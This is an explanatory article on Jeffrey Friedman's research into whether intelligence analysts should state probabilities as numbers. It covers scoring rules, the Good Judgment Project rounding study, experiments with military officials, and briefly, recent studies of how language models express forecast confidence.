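# The value of precise numeric probabilities: Jeffrey Friedman's research on analytic judgment

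## Why do analysts avoid putting numbers on their judgments?

Jeffrey Friedman is a political scientist at Dartmouth College who studies how foreign policy analysts express uncertainty, and what is lost when they write "likely" or "a fair chance" instead of a number. Intelligence officers and military planners make such judgments constantly, mostly about events with no close precedent, and most of them prefer words. Friedman thinks they should usually give the number as well. His best-known evidence is *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which found that rounding forecasters' numbers to match common verbal phrases makes the forecasts less accurate. He made the wider case in his book *War and Chance* (2019).

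The planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion is a standard example of the problem. In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara their evaluation of an early version of the plan, in which about a thousand Cuban exiles would land in Cuba and try to bring down Fidel Castro's government. They wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Friedman and colleagues relate that the chiefs had put the probability at about 30 percent among themselves. David Gray, the brigadier general who wrote the report, expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". President Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favorable, and he authorized the invasion, which failed. Sixteen years later Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

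The memo contained another encouraging judgment, a favorable assessment of the chance of initial military success, though the chiefs made ultimate success depend on a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. Kennedy might have gone ahead even if the chiefs had written "30 percent," but he could hardly have mistaken that for better than even odds.

US intelligence officials had worried about this kind of misreading for years. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, took as his example an official estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimating board, thought the analysts' duty was to decide how likely the attack was and then find language that conveyed exactly that. One way to do so is to fix the meaning of the words in advance. The current list is in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from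 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts must choose from one of two sets of terms:

| Phrase | Alternative | Range |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
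| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Under these rules Gray would have had to write "unlikely", and Kennedy would have understood him better. But the list still has one phrase for both 56 percent and 79 percent, and an analyst must already have some idea of the number to pick the right phrase.

### The case against numbers

Mark Lowenthal, a veteran of US intelligence, gives the usual argument for using words instead of numbers in what Friedman and colleagues call arguably the field's most important textbook. He warns that a number risks conveying "a degree of precision that does not exist". He asks how 6 chances in 10 differs from 7 in 10 "beyond greater conviction", since the analyst is relying on gut feeling either way. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the US agencies' most authoritative joint judgments, gave a similar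 reason for its choice of words in *The Iraq Estimate* in January 2007, saying that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Both objections are about false precision, which means stating a number more precisely than the knowledge behind it supports.

John Stuart Mill held that probabilities "are of no real value" unless they come from a large body of reliable data. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that on some matters there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatsoever". Many scholars of international relations would put most of world politics in that category, because a small change in a situation can lead to a very different result. Another argument is that experts tend to be too sure of themselves, so a vague phrase could be more accurate than a number if it keeps an analyst from writing 95 percent when 75 would be right.

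Friedman means subjective probabilities, whereas Mill and Keynes wanted probabilities derived from data, like an insurer's. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100 percent) stating how likely a person thinks a claim is, given what that person knows. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2013), Friedman and the Harvard economist Richard Zeckhauser, his most frequent co-author on these questions, describe how to get such a number from someone who claims not to have one. The person chooses between two bets for the same prize. One wins if a certain foreign leader falls by the end of the year, and the other wins if an experimenter draws a red marble from an urn holding 30 red and 70 black. Anyone who prefers the urn puts the leader's fall at 30 percent or less. The experimenter then changes the mix of marbles until the person no longer cares which bet they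 hold, and the share of red marbles at that point is the person's probability that the leader will fall.

So people can still give a number when they lack data, although it may well be a bad one. Researchers can check by measuring calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated analyst gives a set of claims a 70 percent probability, about 70 percent of them come true. In principle, the same check can answer Lowenthal's question. One could collect several hundred judgments made at 6 in 10 and several hundred made at 7 in 10. If the 7-in-10 claims come true more often, the "greater conviction" carried information.

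A good analyst has to be able to discriminate as well as be calibrated, giving high probabilities to the things that happen and low ones to the things that don't. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, give the example of a meteorologist who works where it rains one day in ten and predicts a 10 percent chance of rain every morning. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

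A Defense Intelligence Agency survey offers weak evidence against the idea that policymakers will not put up with numbers. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio 2014) reports that in January 1976 the agency began printing percentages in some of its reports, along with letters grading its confidence in the sources. The agency then asked 750 readers what they thought. Of the 128 who replied, a majority favored the percentages and few liked the letters. The agency dropped the letters and kept quantifying its major judgments until at least August 1977. The response rate was only 17 percent, however, and readers who liked the percentages may not have understood them.

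### Assessing uncertainty and rewarding honesty

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) think the problem starts with how analysts understand their job. Much of analysts' training treats a question as having one right answer, so any remaining uncertainty is a sign of unfinished work. They think analysts should assess uncertainty rather than try to eliminate it, by setting out the outcomes that matter, how likely each one is, and what would follow from it. On this view, new information may properly leave an analyst with more possibilities than before.

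Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser reviewed 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates written between 1964 and 1994. Only 16 (4 percent) used any quantitative indicator of probability, with "close to even" counted as quantitative. Two hundred (53 percent) examined a single possibility without explaining any alternative. Another 70 covered a range of outcomes without indicating, even in words, how probable each was. They counted only one estimate, written in 1990 on the deepening crisis in the Soviet Union, that gave numerical probabilities for more than two outcomes, though they acknowledge in a footnote that a 1992 estimate on Russia did much the same in a less compact form. The survey ends two decades before the current lexicon, so it reflects older practice.

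Vague wording does the most harm when probabilities are small. Cold War estimates regularly described a Soviet attack on the United States or its allies as unlikely, which everyone already believed. Policymakers needed to know whether "unlikely" meant one chance in a hundred each year or one in ten thousand, because these would justify very different defenses. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest steps of five percentage points for most judgments and finer steps only for small probabilities.

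Even people who accept all this can discourage honest probabilities by the way they score analysts. Intelligence officials like to speak of an analyst's "batting average", a baseball term for the share of attempts that succeed. Scoring analysts this way rewards false certainty, even though it allows for some error. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine an analyst in spring 2012 who believes that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, has a 60 percent chance of staying in power through the year. If she simply predicts that he will stay, she has a 0.6 probability of scoring one point, so she expects 0.6 points. If she instead reports 60 percent and 40 percent, and earns whatever probability she gave to the outcome that occurs, she expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, which is 0.08 lower. Overstating her confidence by any amount raises her expected score, because if she states a probability *r*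 that Assad stays, she expects 0.4 + 0.2*r* points, which keeps rising until *r* reaches 1.

The Brier score removes this incentive. It is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over forecasts, and lower is better. If the same analyst says 60 percent, her penalty is 0.4² = 0.16 when Assad stays and 0.6² = 0.36 when he goes. She expects 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she says 100 percent, she pays nothing when he stays and a full 1 when he goes, so she expects 0.40. In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *r* expects a penalty of

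(*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The analyst controls only the left-hand term, which is zero when she reports what she believes. Statisticians call any measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

Brier scores need careful handling because the right-hand term, *p*(1 − *p*), depends on how predictable the event is. Nobody can expect to do better than 0.25 on coin flips, while a forecaster who gives the correct 1-in-13 chance of an ace on top of a shuffled deck will average about 0.07 without being any more skilled. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore compare scores only between analysts who work on similar questions.

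### Probability is not confidence

Intelligence analysts also express doubt by stating their analytic confidence, which causes its own problems. Analytic confidence is how sound a basis an analyst has for a probability, as distinct from the probability itself. Most people would give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads with very high confidence. The front matter of the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an estimate of that country's nuclear intentions, draws the distinction correctly. There, high confidence generally means good information or a question that permits a solid judgment, and low confidence means questionable or fragmentary information.

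The drafters then largely ignored it. They opened by judging "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003 but did not say how likely this was, so a president reading the judgment could not tell whether the agencies meant 75 percent or 95. Friedman and Zeckhauser count 19 places in the key judgments where "confidence" stands in for probability. A few claims do include both, such as the National Intelligence Council's assessment "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some weapons-usable fissile material, so the two scholars overstate the point when they write that none does. ODNI now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but still expects them to explain both.

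President Obama's advisers used numbers in spring 2011 when they debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. In the account that Friedman and Zeckhauser follow, the CIA officer leading the search put the chance as high as 95 percent, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60, most people were around 80, and some went as low as 40 or 30. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on fifty-fifty.

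Friedman and Zeckhauser think the advisers should have given the president one number, and they use urns to explain why. Suppose a draw from one urn wins 40 percent of the time and a draw from another wins 80 percent, and you must choose an urn without knowing which is which. Your chance of winning is 60 percent, the average. Acting on any other figure means treating one urn as more likely than the other, which you have no reason to do. If you thought you were twice as likely to have the 80 percent urn, your chance would be 67 percent. Averaging the estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent with equal weight gives 69 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser would also adjust the weights, because the lowest estimate came from a "red team" told to be skeptical and the highest from someone who may have been too close to the search. Analysts are better placed than a president to make that adjustment.

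Obama could not judge from the spread of figures whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts separately state an estimate's "responsiveness", meaning how far it might move with new intelligence over, say, the next month. Two briefings could both put the chance at 70 percent. In the first, the agencies have run out of ways to learn more and expect their estimate to be somewhere between 60 and 80 percent in a month. In the second, there is a 35 percent chance of confirming that bin Laden is there, a 15 percent chance of ruling it out, and a 50 percent chance of learning nothing. The case for delay is far stronger in the second briefing, but labels such as "moderate confidence" would not show this.

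Parts of this solution are open to dispute. Most people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. Friedman and Zeckhauser treat that preference as a mistake, and argue that caution should affect the decision to launch a raid but not the probability. Some decision theorists disagree, and hold that a range is the honest report when evidence is thin. Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that averaging also requires everyone to have seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts both start at 5 percent for the chance that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns of secret arms imports and goes to 30 percent; the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes to 40. The average is 35, but an analyst who knew both facts would presumably go above 40. The main participants in the Abbottabad debate had probably seen much the same intelligence, which makes 69 percent a more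 defensible figure than it would be if each had seen a different piece.

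## Does rounding a forecast make it less accurate?

A figure like 69 percent is worth reporting only if judgments that precise carry information. Too few old intelligence estimates contain numbers to test this, so Friedman and his co-authors used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team whose volunteers forecast world events from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The volunteers entered percentages for questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date, and they could revise them until the question closed. IARPA chose the questions for their relevance to foreign policy and did not try to pick ones that suited statistical models.

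Friedman and colleagues kept only yes-or-no questions and people who had made at least 25 predictions in a year. That left 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions.

They then divided the probability scale into bins, meaning segments that count as a single category. The official lexicon has seven. Phrases such as "we judge" or "we assess" amount to two, since they tell a reader only that a claim is more likely than not. Low, moderate and high confidence amount to three when analysts use them to convey probability, as they often do. For each scheme, the test had four steps:

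1. Compute a group's Brier score on a question from the original forecasts.
2. Move every forecast to the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, anything from 67 to 100 percent becomes 83.3 percent.
3. Compute the Brier score again.
4. Take the percentage change, which is the rounding error. If the score goes from 0.160 to 0.200, the rounding error is 25 percent.

A positive rounding error means that the original numbers were more accurate than the rounded ones. Friedman and colleagues call this extra accuracy "returns to precision." Returns could also be negative, if precise numbers mostly let people overstate their case.

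Forecasts on the same question are not independent, because they share an outcome and many are revisions of a forecaster's earlier answer. Friedman and colleagues therefore treated the question as the unit of analysis. This cut their sample from 888,328 forecasts to at most 380 questions and made small effects harder to detect.

### Why rounding should cost anything

The article measures how much accuracy is lost by rounding but does not derive the loss, which follows from the earlier formula for the expected Brier penalty. Replacing a calibrated forecaster's *p* with *r* adds (*p* − *r*)² to that penalty. If forecasts are spread evenly across a bin of width *w*, the average addition is *w*²/12, which is 0.021 for two bins, 0.0017 for seven, and 0.0008 for steps of ten percentage points.

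Doubling the number of bins therefore recovers three quarters of the accuracy lost to rounding, and each further doubling recovers less. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) expected these diminishing returns in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, an early draft of the study, but saw no theoretical way to say where the returns would become negligible.

Real forecasters are not perfectly calibrated. Suppose the events to which someone gives probability *p* really happen with frequency *q*. Rounding to *r* then changes the expected score by

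(*r* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)²,

which is negative, an improvement, whenever *r* is closer to the truth than *p* was. Take a forecast of 0.97. With seven equal bins it moves to 0.929. If such events do happen 97 percent of the time, rounding adds 0.0017 to the expected score. If they happen only 90 percent of the time, rounding lowers it by 0.0041. The break-even point is about 95 percent. So a blunt scale can help an overconfident forecaster, which is what defenders of vague language have suggested.

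A standard breakdown of the Brier score explains how both effects can occur. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes three parts of the average score: one that depends only on how often events happen, one that measures how closely the forecasts in each bin match the actual frequency, and one, called resolution, that measures how well the bins separate likelier events from less likely ones. Merging bins can reduce resolution but never increase it. Merging may also improve the match with actual frequencies, so the net effect on the score depends on the forecaster.

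### What rounding did cost

In the table below, superforecasters are the top 2 percent of the project's forecasters in a given year. They generally stayed ahead in later years, so their lead was not just luck. The percentages show how much accuracy forecasts lost when they were rounded.

| Group | Original Brier score | Official lexicon | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
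| All forecasters, mean | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| All forecasters, median | 0.121 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Superforecasters, mean | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.032 | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Every figure is positive, and all but the 1.9 percent mean are statistically distinguishable from zero. The losses behind that mean varied too much from question to question. Even untrained people working alone, the weakest group, lost 15 percent on average when their forecasts were rounded into two bins.

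The case against "we judge" and similar phrases is therefore strong, but the case against the official lexicon is much weaker. Rounding to the lexicon's categories worsens a score of 0.153 by 0.7 percent, or about a thousandth of a point. The lexicon does better on average than seven equal bins because its outermost categories are only a few points wide, so rounding barely changes a forecast of 2 percent. The test also understates the accuracy lost by using words, because it assumes that readers take each phrase to mean exactly its midpoint, which leaves out misreadings like Kennedy's.

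The superforecasters' percentages look enormous partly because they start from such low scores. Suppose a group puts 2 percent on an event that does not happen. Its score is 0.0004. Rounded into the lowest of seven equal bins, the forecast becomes 7.1 percent and the score 0.0051, nearly thirteen times as large, though it has risen by less than half a hundredth of a point. A few questions like that can pull a mean up to 40 percent. The medians are a better guide. A tenth of 0.032 is about 0.003, and 1.2 percent of 0.121 is about 0.0015, so superforecasters lost roughly twice as much as the whole pool in absolute terms, and not eight times as much. (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give the 40.4 percent as 10.4, probably a misprint.)

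Friedman and colleagues also looked at each of the seven equal bins separately. Lowenthal had asked how 6 chances in 10 differ from 7 in 10. Both fall in the bin that runs from 57 to 71 percent. Rounding the forecasts in that bin to its midpoint reduced accuracy by an average of 2.3 percent for all forecasters and 7 percent for superforecasters, so distinctions within the bin did carry some information.

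The exception was at the two ends of the scale, below about 14 percent and above 86. There, rounding made the whole pool's score 3.4 percent worse on average but improved the median by 0.5 percent. Under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, rounding improved the average too, and improved the median by 7.5 percent. The likely reason is overconfidence, since 19 percent of all forecasts were exactly 0 or 100 percent, and a forecaster who says 0 and is wrong takes the worst possible penalty. Superforecasters' median score at the ends of the scale, however, got 32 percent worse after rounding.

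Discussing an earlier draft in *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, an article for the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities, Friedman said that forecasters "achieved their highest returns to precision when describing very small probabilities" and could reliably tell a 2 percent chance from a 5 percent one. In the published results, the first claim holds for superforecasters but not for the pool. The published test by bins doesn't directly address the second claim, because it rounds both 2 and 5 percent to 7 percent.

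### How fine a scale the forecasts support

Friedman and colleagues looked for the coarsest scale that could be used for each question without a detectable loss of accuracy. They rounded the forecasts into more and more bins until the median rounding error was no longer statistically greater than zero. This threshold averaged 6.1 bins across 375 questions. It exceeded seven for 42 percent of them, and for the other 58 percent the test found no reliable loss from a seven-bin scale. The researchers also sorted the questions into eleven regions and fifteen topics, but these categories did little to predict which questions had high thresholds.

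They also estimated thresholds for individual forecasters. The average superforecaster's threshold was 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. For a typical forecaster who wasn't a superforecaster, the simplest of their regressions gives a threshold of about 3.6 bins.

That last number is awkward for Friedman's argument because it is lower than seven, and an agency could cite it to defend even cruder language than the present lexicon. But the threshold depends on how much data each person supplied. When someone has answered only a few dozen questions, the test is unlikely to detect a small loss of accuracy. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly why people who answered more questions had higher thresholds. When they pooled the untrained individuals, rounding to the official lexicon reduced even that group's accuracy by a statistically significant 0.5 percent.

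None of this shows that the difference between 63 and 64 percent is useful. If the true probability is 64 percent, forecasting 63 adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. A difference that small would need roughly 37,000 independent events to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance, and the study covered 380 questions. The strongest direct evidence that small differences matter comes from an earlier test, described by Mellers and colleagues, in which rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points made them significantly less accurate.

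Forty-nine percent of the forecasts were multiples of ten, and another 25 percent were other multiples of five. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites research finding that superforecasters were more likely to use the single percentage points in between. But avoiding round numbers does not by itself make a forecaster precise. Once Friedman and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the share of a person's forecasts that were not multiples of ten had no significant relationship with that person's threshold.

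Accuracy, training and teamwork did predict a forecaster's threshold. In the same regressions, a forecaster whose accuracy was one standard deviation better had a threshold 1.6 to 1.8 bins higher. The project had randomly assigned some people to an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, and some to teams. Training raised the threshold by about two thirds of a bin, and teamwork by about half a bin or a little less. Numeracy, education and several measures of cognitive style had almost no predictive value. These results give little support to the argument that the intelligence analysts Sherman Kent called "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians", should be excused from using numbers because they are bad with them.

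### How far the result reaches

One of the four caveats Friedman and colleagues list is that the project did not randomize the response scale, so it did not compare people who answered in words with people who answered in numbers. They think this does little harm, since choosing a phrase from the lexicon already requires a rough numerical estimate. They add that a true experiment would be hard to score, because there is no way to know whether "high confidence" meant 70 or 90 percent. This is a fair defense of rounding as a method, but it leaves open whether people think differently when they know they will have to give a number.

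The second caveat is that the study did not cover forecasts that look several years ahead, where fine distinctions might be worth much less. The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed. To check whether easy forecasts explained the result, Friedman and colleagues separated out 109,240 "lay-ups", near-certain forecasts made within two weeks of closing, and split the rest into three equal groups by time horizon. The findings were generally consistent across all four groups.

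Third, all the questions were about the future. Intelligence analysts also judge present facts, such as whether a terrorist is in a certain building. Friedman and colleagues expect people to be more precise about present facts, but they have no data on this.

The forecasters were volunteers, 83 percent of them male and 74 percent American, and more than half had postgraduate training. The results may not apply to professional analysts, who might do worse, or might do better because they work in closer teams, train for longer and make such judgments every day. Forecasters who had both training and a team are probably the nearest comparison in the data. Their accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 percent under the official lexicon and 17.8 percent under three bins.

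### Is rounding the right test?

Some forecasters reject, with good reason, the conclusion that distinctions finer than six or eleven bins are noise. Failing to detect a loss of accuracy doesn't show that there is none. For a calibrated forecaster, the loss from rounding, *w*²/12, shrinks quickly as bins get narrower but never reaches zero. Rounding would be harmless only if people thought in a few separate levels and the variation between them meant nothing, which is hard to believe. Someone who says 12 percent may be torn between 10 and 15 but leaning toward 10, and rounding the forecast to either number discards that hesitation.

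A one percent loss in accuracy is often too small to matter. But people multiply probabilities together, and rounding 12 percent to 10 lowers the product by a sixth. If a decision depends on the difference between 10 and 12 percent, the best response is to study the question further. When there is no time for that, the unrounded number is the better guess.

These forecasters would keep the number and also state its resilience, meaning how little they expect it to move with more evidence or thought. An analyst might put the chance that a ceasefire lasts until June at 12 percent and add that another day's work would probably shift the figure by about five points. Resilience is close to the "responsiveness" that Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted presidents to hear about, but it covers further thought as well as new intelligence.

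The extra clause takes up space, but it addresses a problem in how people interpret numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, reviews research showing that listeners take round numbers as approximate and numbers like 52 as exact. Saying "50" when the figure is 52 is usually acceptable, but saying "52" when it is 50 can seem misleading. Without the clause, 12 percent may therefore suggest more knowledge than the analyst has. Rounding it to 10 avoids that impression but loses accuracy, and it still doesn't tell the reader how reliable the estimate is.

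A more technical criticism is that equal bins treat 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as practically the same forecast, though the odds differ tenfold, but can put 55 and 60 percent in different bins. Critics propose working in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which stretches out the ends of the scale. They also object that rounding gives erratic results in small samples, since it sometimes moves a forecast toward the right answer by luck. They would instead add increasing amounts of random noise to the log-odds and see how much it takes to make the logarithmic score noticeably worse.

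Log-odds are a sensible scale for rare events, but the noise test has a serious flaw. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so a forecast's score if the event occurs and its score if it doesn't differ by the log-odds. Noise that averages zero leaves the average log-odds unchanged, so the expected loss from adding it is the same whether or not the event happens and depends only on the forecasts themselves. An expert and someone choosing numbers at random would have the same expected loss if they had written down the same set of numbers. Rounding avoids this problem because its effect on accuracy depends on how often the events happen. It also matches what an agency does when it makes analysts choose from a list of phrases.

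### Newer evidence

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the 2018 test, with either people or language models. The closest work on models is on related questions.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, including Tetlock, trained versions of one language model to forecast news events, each with a different proper scoring rule as its reward. On 965 new questions, the versions trained on the Brier score and the logarithmic score were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653. The first seemed to draw more on relevant information and the second to have less random scatter in its forecasts. Rounding discards information but can also remove some scatter, so two forecasters with the same Brier score might lose quite different amounts of accuracy from rounding. The experiment did not test this, because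 it varied the training and not how finely the forecasts were expressed.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) varied the scale on which language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated their confidence. The models answered knowledge, mathematics and common-misconception questions and gave their confidence in each answer as a whole number. On a scale from 0 to 100, each of the six main models used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up at least 78 percent of its answers. Dai and Wang also tested scales with maximums of 5, 10, 20 and 50. They measured how much of the available information about whether an answer was right was reflected in the stated confidence, with 1 meaning all of it. The 0–20 scale scored highest for every model. GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 on it, compared with 0.92 on the 0–100 scale and 0.84 on the 0–5 scale.

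For these models, a scale equivalent to five-point steps did better than one-point steps, while a six-level scale did worse than either. This does not contradict the 2018 result, because Friedman and colleagues rounded numbers that people had already chosen, whereas Dai and Wang changed the scale before the models answered, which can change the answer itself. Confidence in a quiz answer also differs from a forecast about world politics.

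## Do explicit numbers help or mislead the people who use them?

President Obama later told a reporter that his advisers' percentages for Abbottabad had "disguised uncertainty as opposed to actually providing you with more useful information". Even an informative forecast can do harm if writing it makes the analyst overconfident or if a president who reads it trusts it too much.

In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) argues that analysts can form coherent probabilities about world politics, that these probabilities are informative, that analysts can defend them politically, and that leaders can use them. Leaders sometimes need them to tell whether a strategy is making acceptable progress. James Mattis, later defense secretary, wrote in 2008 that accurately predicting the outcome of a military action was "not scientifically possible". Friedman replies that if this were literally true, nobody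 could say that one policy was more likely to work than another. He also thinks that the worse people are at these judgments, the more they need to preserve whatever insight they have.

Friedman finds that during the Vietnam War, US officials at the highest levels debated which option had the best prospects, or whether an action was necessary, without asking how likely it was to work. This habit persisted. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) quotes General Stanley McChrystal telling Obama in 2009 that 40,000 more troops for Afghanistan offered "the best prospect for success", but the best option could still have been unlikely to succeed.

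Friedman thinks vague wording may expose analysts to more blame than numbers do, because it lets critics make a judgment look worse than it was. Many analysts fear the opposite. After the Bay of Pigs, President Kennedy complained that the Joint Chiefs "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work", despite their private doubts. Vagueness can also protect an analyst, who can explain later that "a fair chance" never meant much. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who interprets the phrase after things go wrong, as Kennedy did after the Bay of Pigs.

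Reviewers admired the reasoning in *War and Chance* more than they expected it to change anything. Brian Rathbun, in a review that Friedman quotes on his website, called it the best book on improving decisions through empirical analysis since Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. A.W. Purdue (2019), writing in *Times Higher Education*, doubted that replacing "very likely" with 80 percent would achieve much. Friedman answers this with the forecasting data. Purdue also thought that knowing more about the divisions in Iraqi society might have helped more than probabilistic reasoning, but a good estimate would draw on that knowledge. His objection that nobody can assign a probability to a threat they haven't imagined is harder to answer. An analyst can cut 95 percent to 85 to allow for surprises, but has little basis for choosing the size of the cut.

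A CIA analyst writing under the pen name Charles Heard (2019) praised *War and Chance* in the agency's journal as closely reasoned but found it "curiously devoid" of the politics of policymaking. Heard argued that advisers compare options within an existing policy because they rarely get to reconsider the policy itself. Friedman's partial answer is to have advisers argue rival positions in front of the leader, so that stating the odds becomes normal. But McNamara's part in the Bay of Pigs supports Heard. By his own account, McNamara believed the plan was the best opportunity the United States would get to overthrow Castro even though he knew the chiefs thought it unlikely to work, so he would have learned nothing new from a number.

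### How readers respond to numbers

Critics who warn of "illusions of rigor" think numbers will make decision makers act on weak evidence. Friedman and colleagues turned this concern into three predictions: numbers would increase support for risky action, make good prospects look better and bad ones worse, and make people less willing to wait for more information.

In 2015 they tested the predictions on 407 officials at two US military colleges and on 1,458 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks. Most participants read three stories, about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Each story came in an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. Some participants saw probabilities as phrases and others saw them as percentages from near the middle of each phrase's range, so "likely" became 65 percent. Participants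 then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting. The 199 officials at one of the colleges, Air University, read only the neutral version of the hostage story.

None of the predictions was correct. Numbers lowered support for action by 0.45 points on Mechanical Turk and by 0.81 points at Air University. Among the 208 officials at the National War College, the drop was only 0.10, which could easily be chance. The reported significance level implies a margin of error from about −0.4 to +0.2, so for this group the result rules out a large increase in support but doesn't establish a decrease. Numbers also did not exaggerate reactions. On Mechanical Turk, support fell most in the neutral versions. Willingness to wait rose, by nearly one point at Air University.

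The extra caution may come partly from how people read the words. Friedman and colleagues cite a review by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz of what people usually mean by such phrases, which puts "unlikely" at 16 percent, "likely" at 69 and "very likely" at 85. In the neutral hostage story, the numeric version replaced "unlikely" with a 35 percent chance of killing or wounding civilians, "likely" with a 65 percent chance that the hostages were there, and "very likely" with an 80 percent chance that soldiers could get them out alive. All three numbers made the mission look worse than the phrases would, as people usually read them. If this explains the result, the numbers corrected a misreading, and they might increase support for a plan if people read its official phrases as meaning worse odds than intended. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the caution came from careful thought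 or from distrust of numbers.

Independent research confirms that readers often miss the official meaning of a probability phrase. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements containing the phrases in the US intelligence directive. On average, 32 percent of interpretations matched the official ranges when readers had no guide, and 66 percent did when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up did not help much. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that readers in 24 countries took the phrases used by the UN's climate panel to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, and that adding numeric ranges reduced the error.

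These results favor a mixed format over words alone. Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel, psychologists who study intelligence analysis, would go further. In *Words or Numbers?* (2021), they accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that less numerate readers may misunderstand them. But they think training can reduce both problems, while words are inherently ambiguous. In a 2022 review, they add that attaching a range to a phrase does too little to prevent misunderstanding. A phrase followed by a single figure, such as "unlikely, about 35 percent", would keep the ease of words and avoid most of the ambiguity.

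### Telling readers how solid a number is

Even a reader who correctly understands "65 percent" doesn't know how much evidence is behind it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide analytic confidence into three components:

- **Reliability of evidence:** how far the judgment rests on evidence about the case, as opposed to the analyst's prior beliefs.
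- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely informed people could differ about the probability.
- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much feasible further study might change the estimate.

In 2007 the CIA director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was "of course" part of a weapons program, but that he could say so only with low confidence because the agency could not find the program's other parts. Bush decided not to strike. Analysts had time to learn more, since they thought the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material. The probability that Osama bin Laden was in Abbottabad was lower, and Obama's advisers disagreed more about it, but by spring 2011 they had run out of practical ways to learn more, and waiting risked losing him.

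To see whether officials use these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 of them at the National War College three decisions to evaluate. They randomly varied the probability by 15 percentage points, and varied each component between a favorable and an unfavorable description. A higher probability, less disagreement and less responsiveness each raised support for acting. More reliable evidence appeared to do so too, but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Responsiveness had its largest effect on willingness to delay, as it should:

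| Average support for delay (1–7) | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials wanted to wait if the analysts disagreed, even when new information probably would not change the estimate. Disagreement made almost no difference to whether they wanted to wait when new information might change it.

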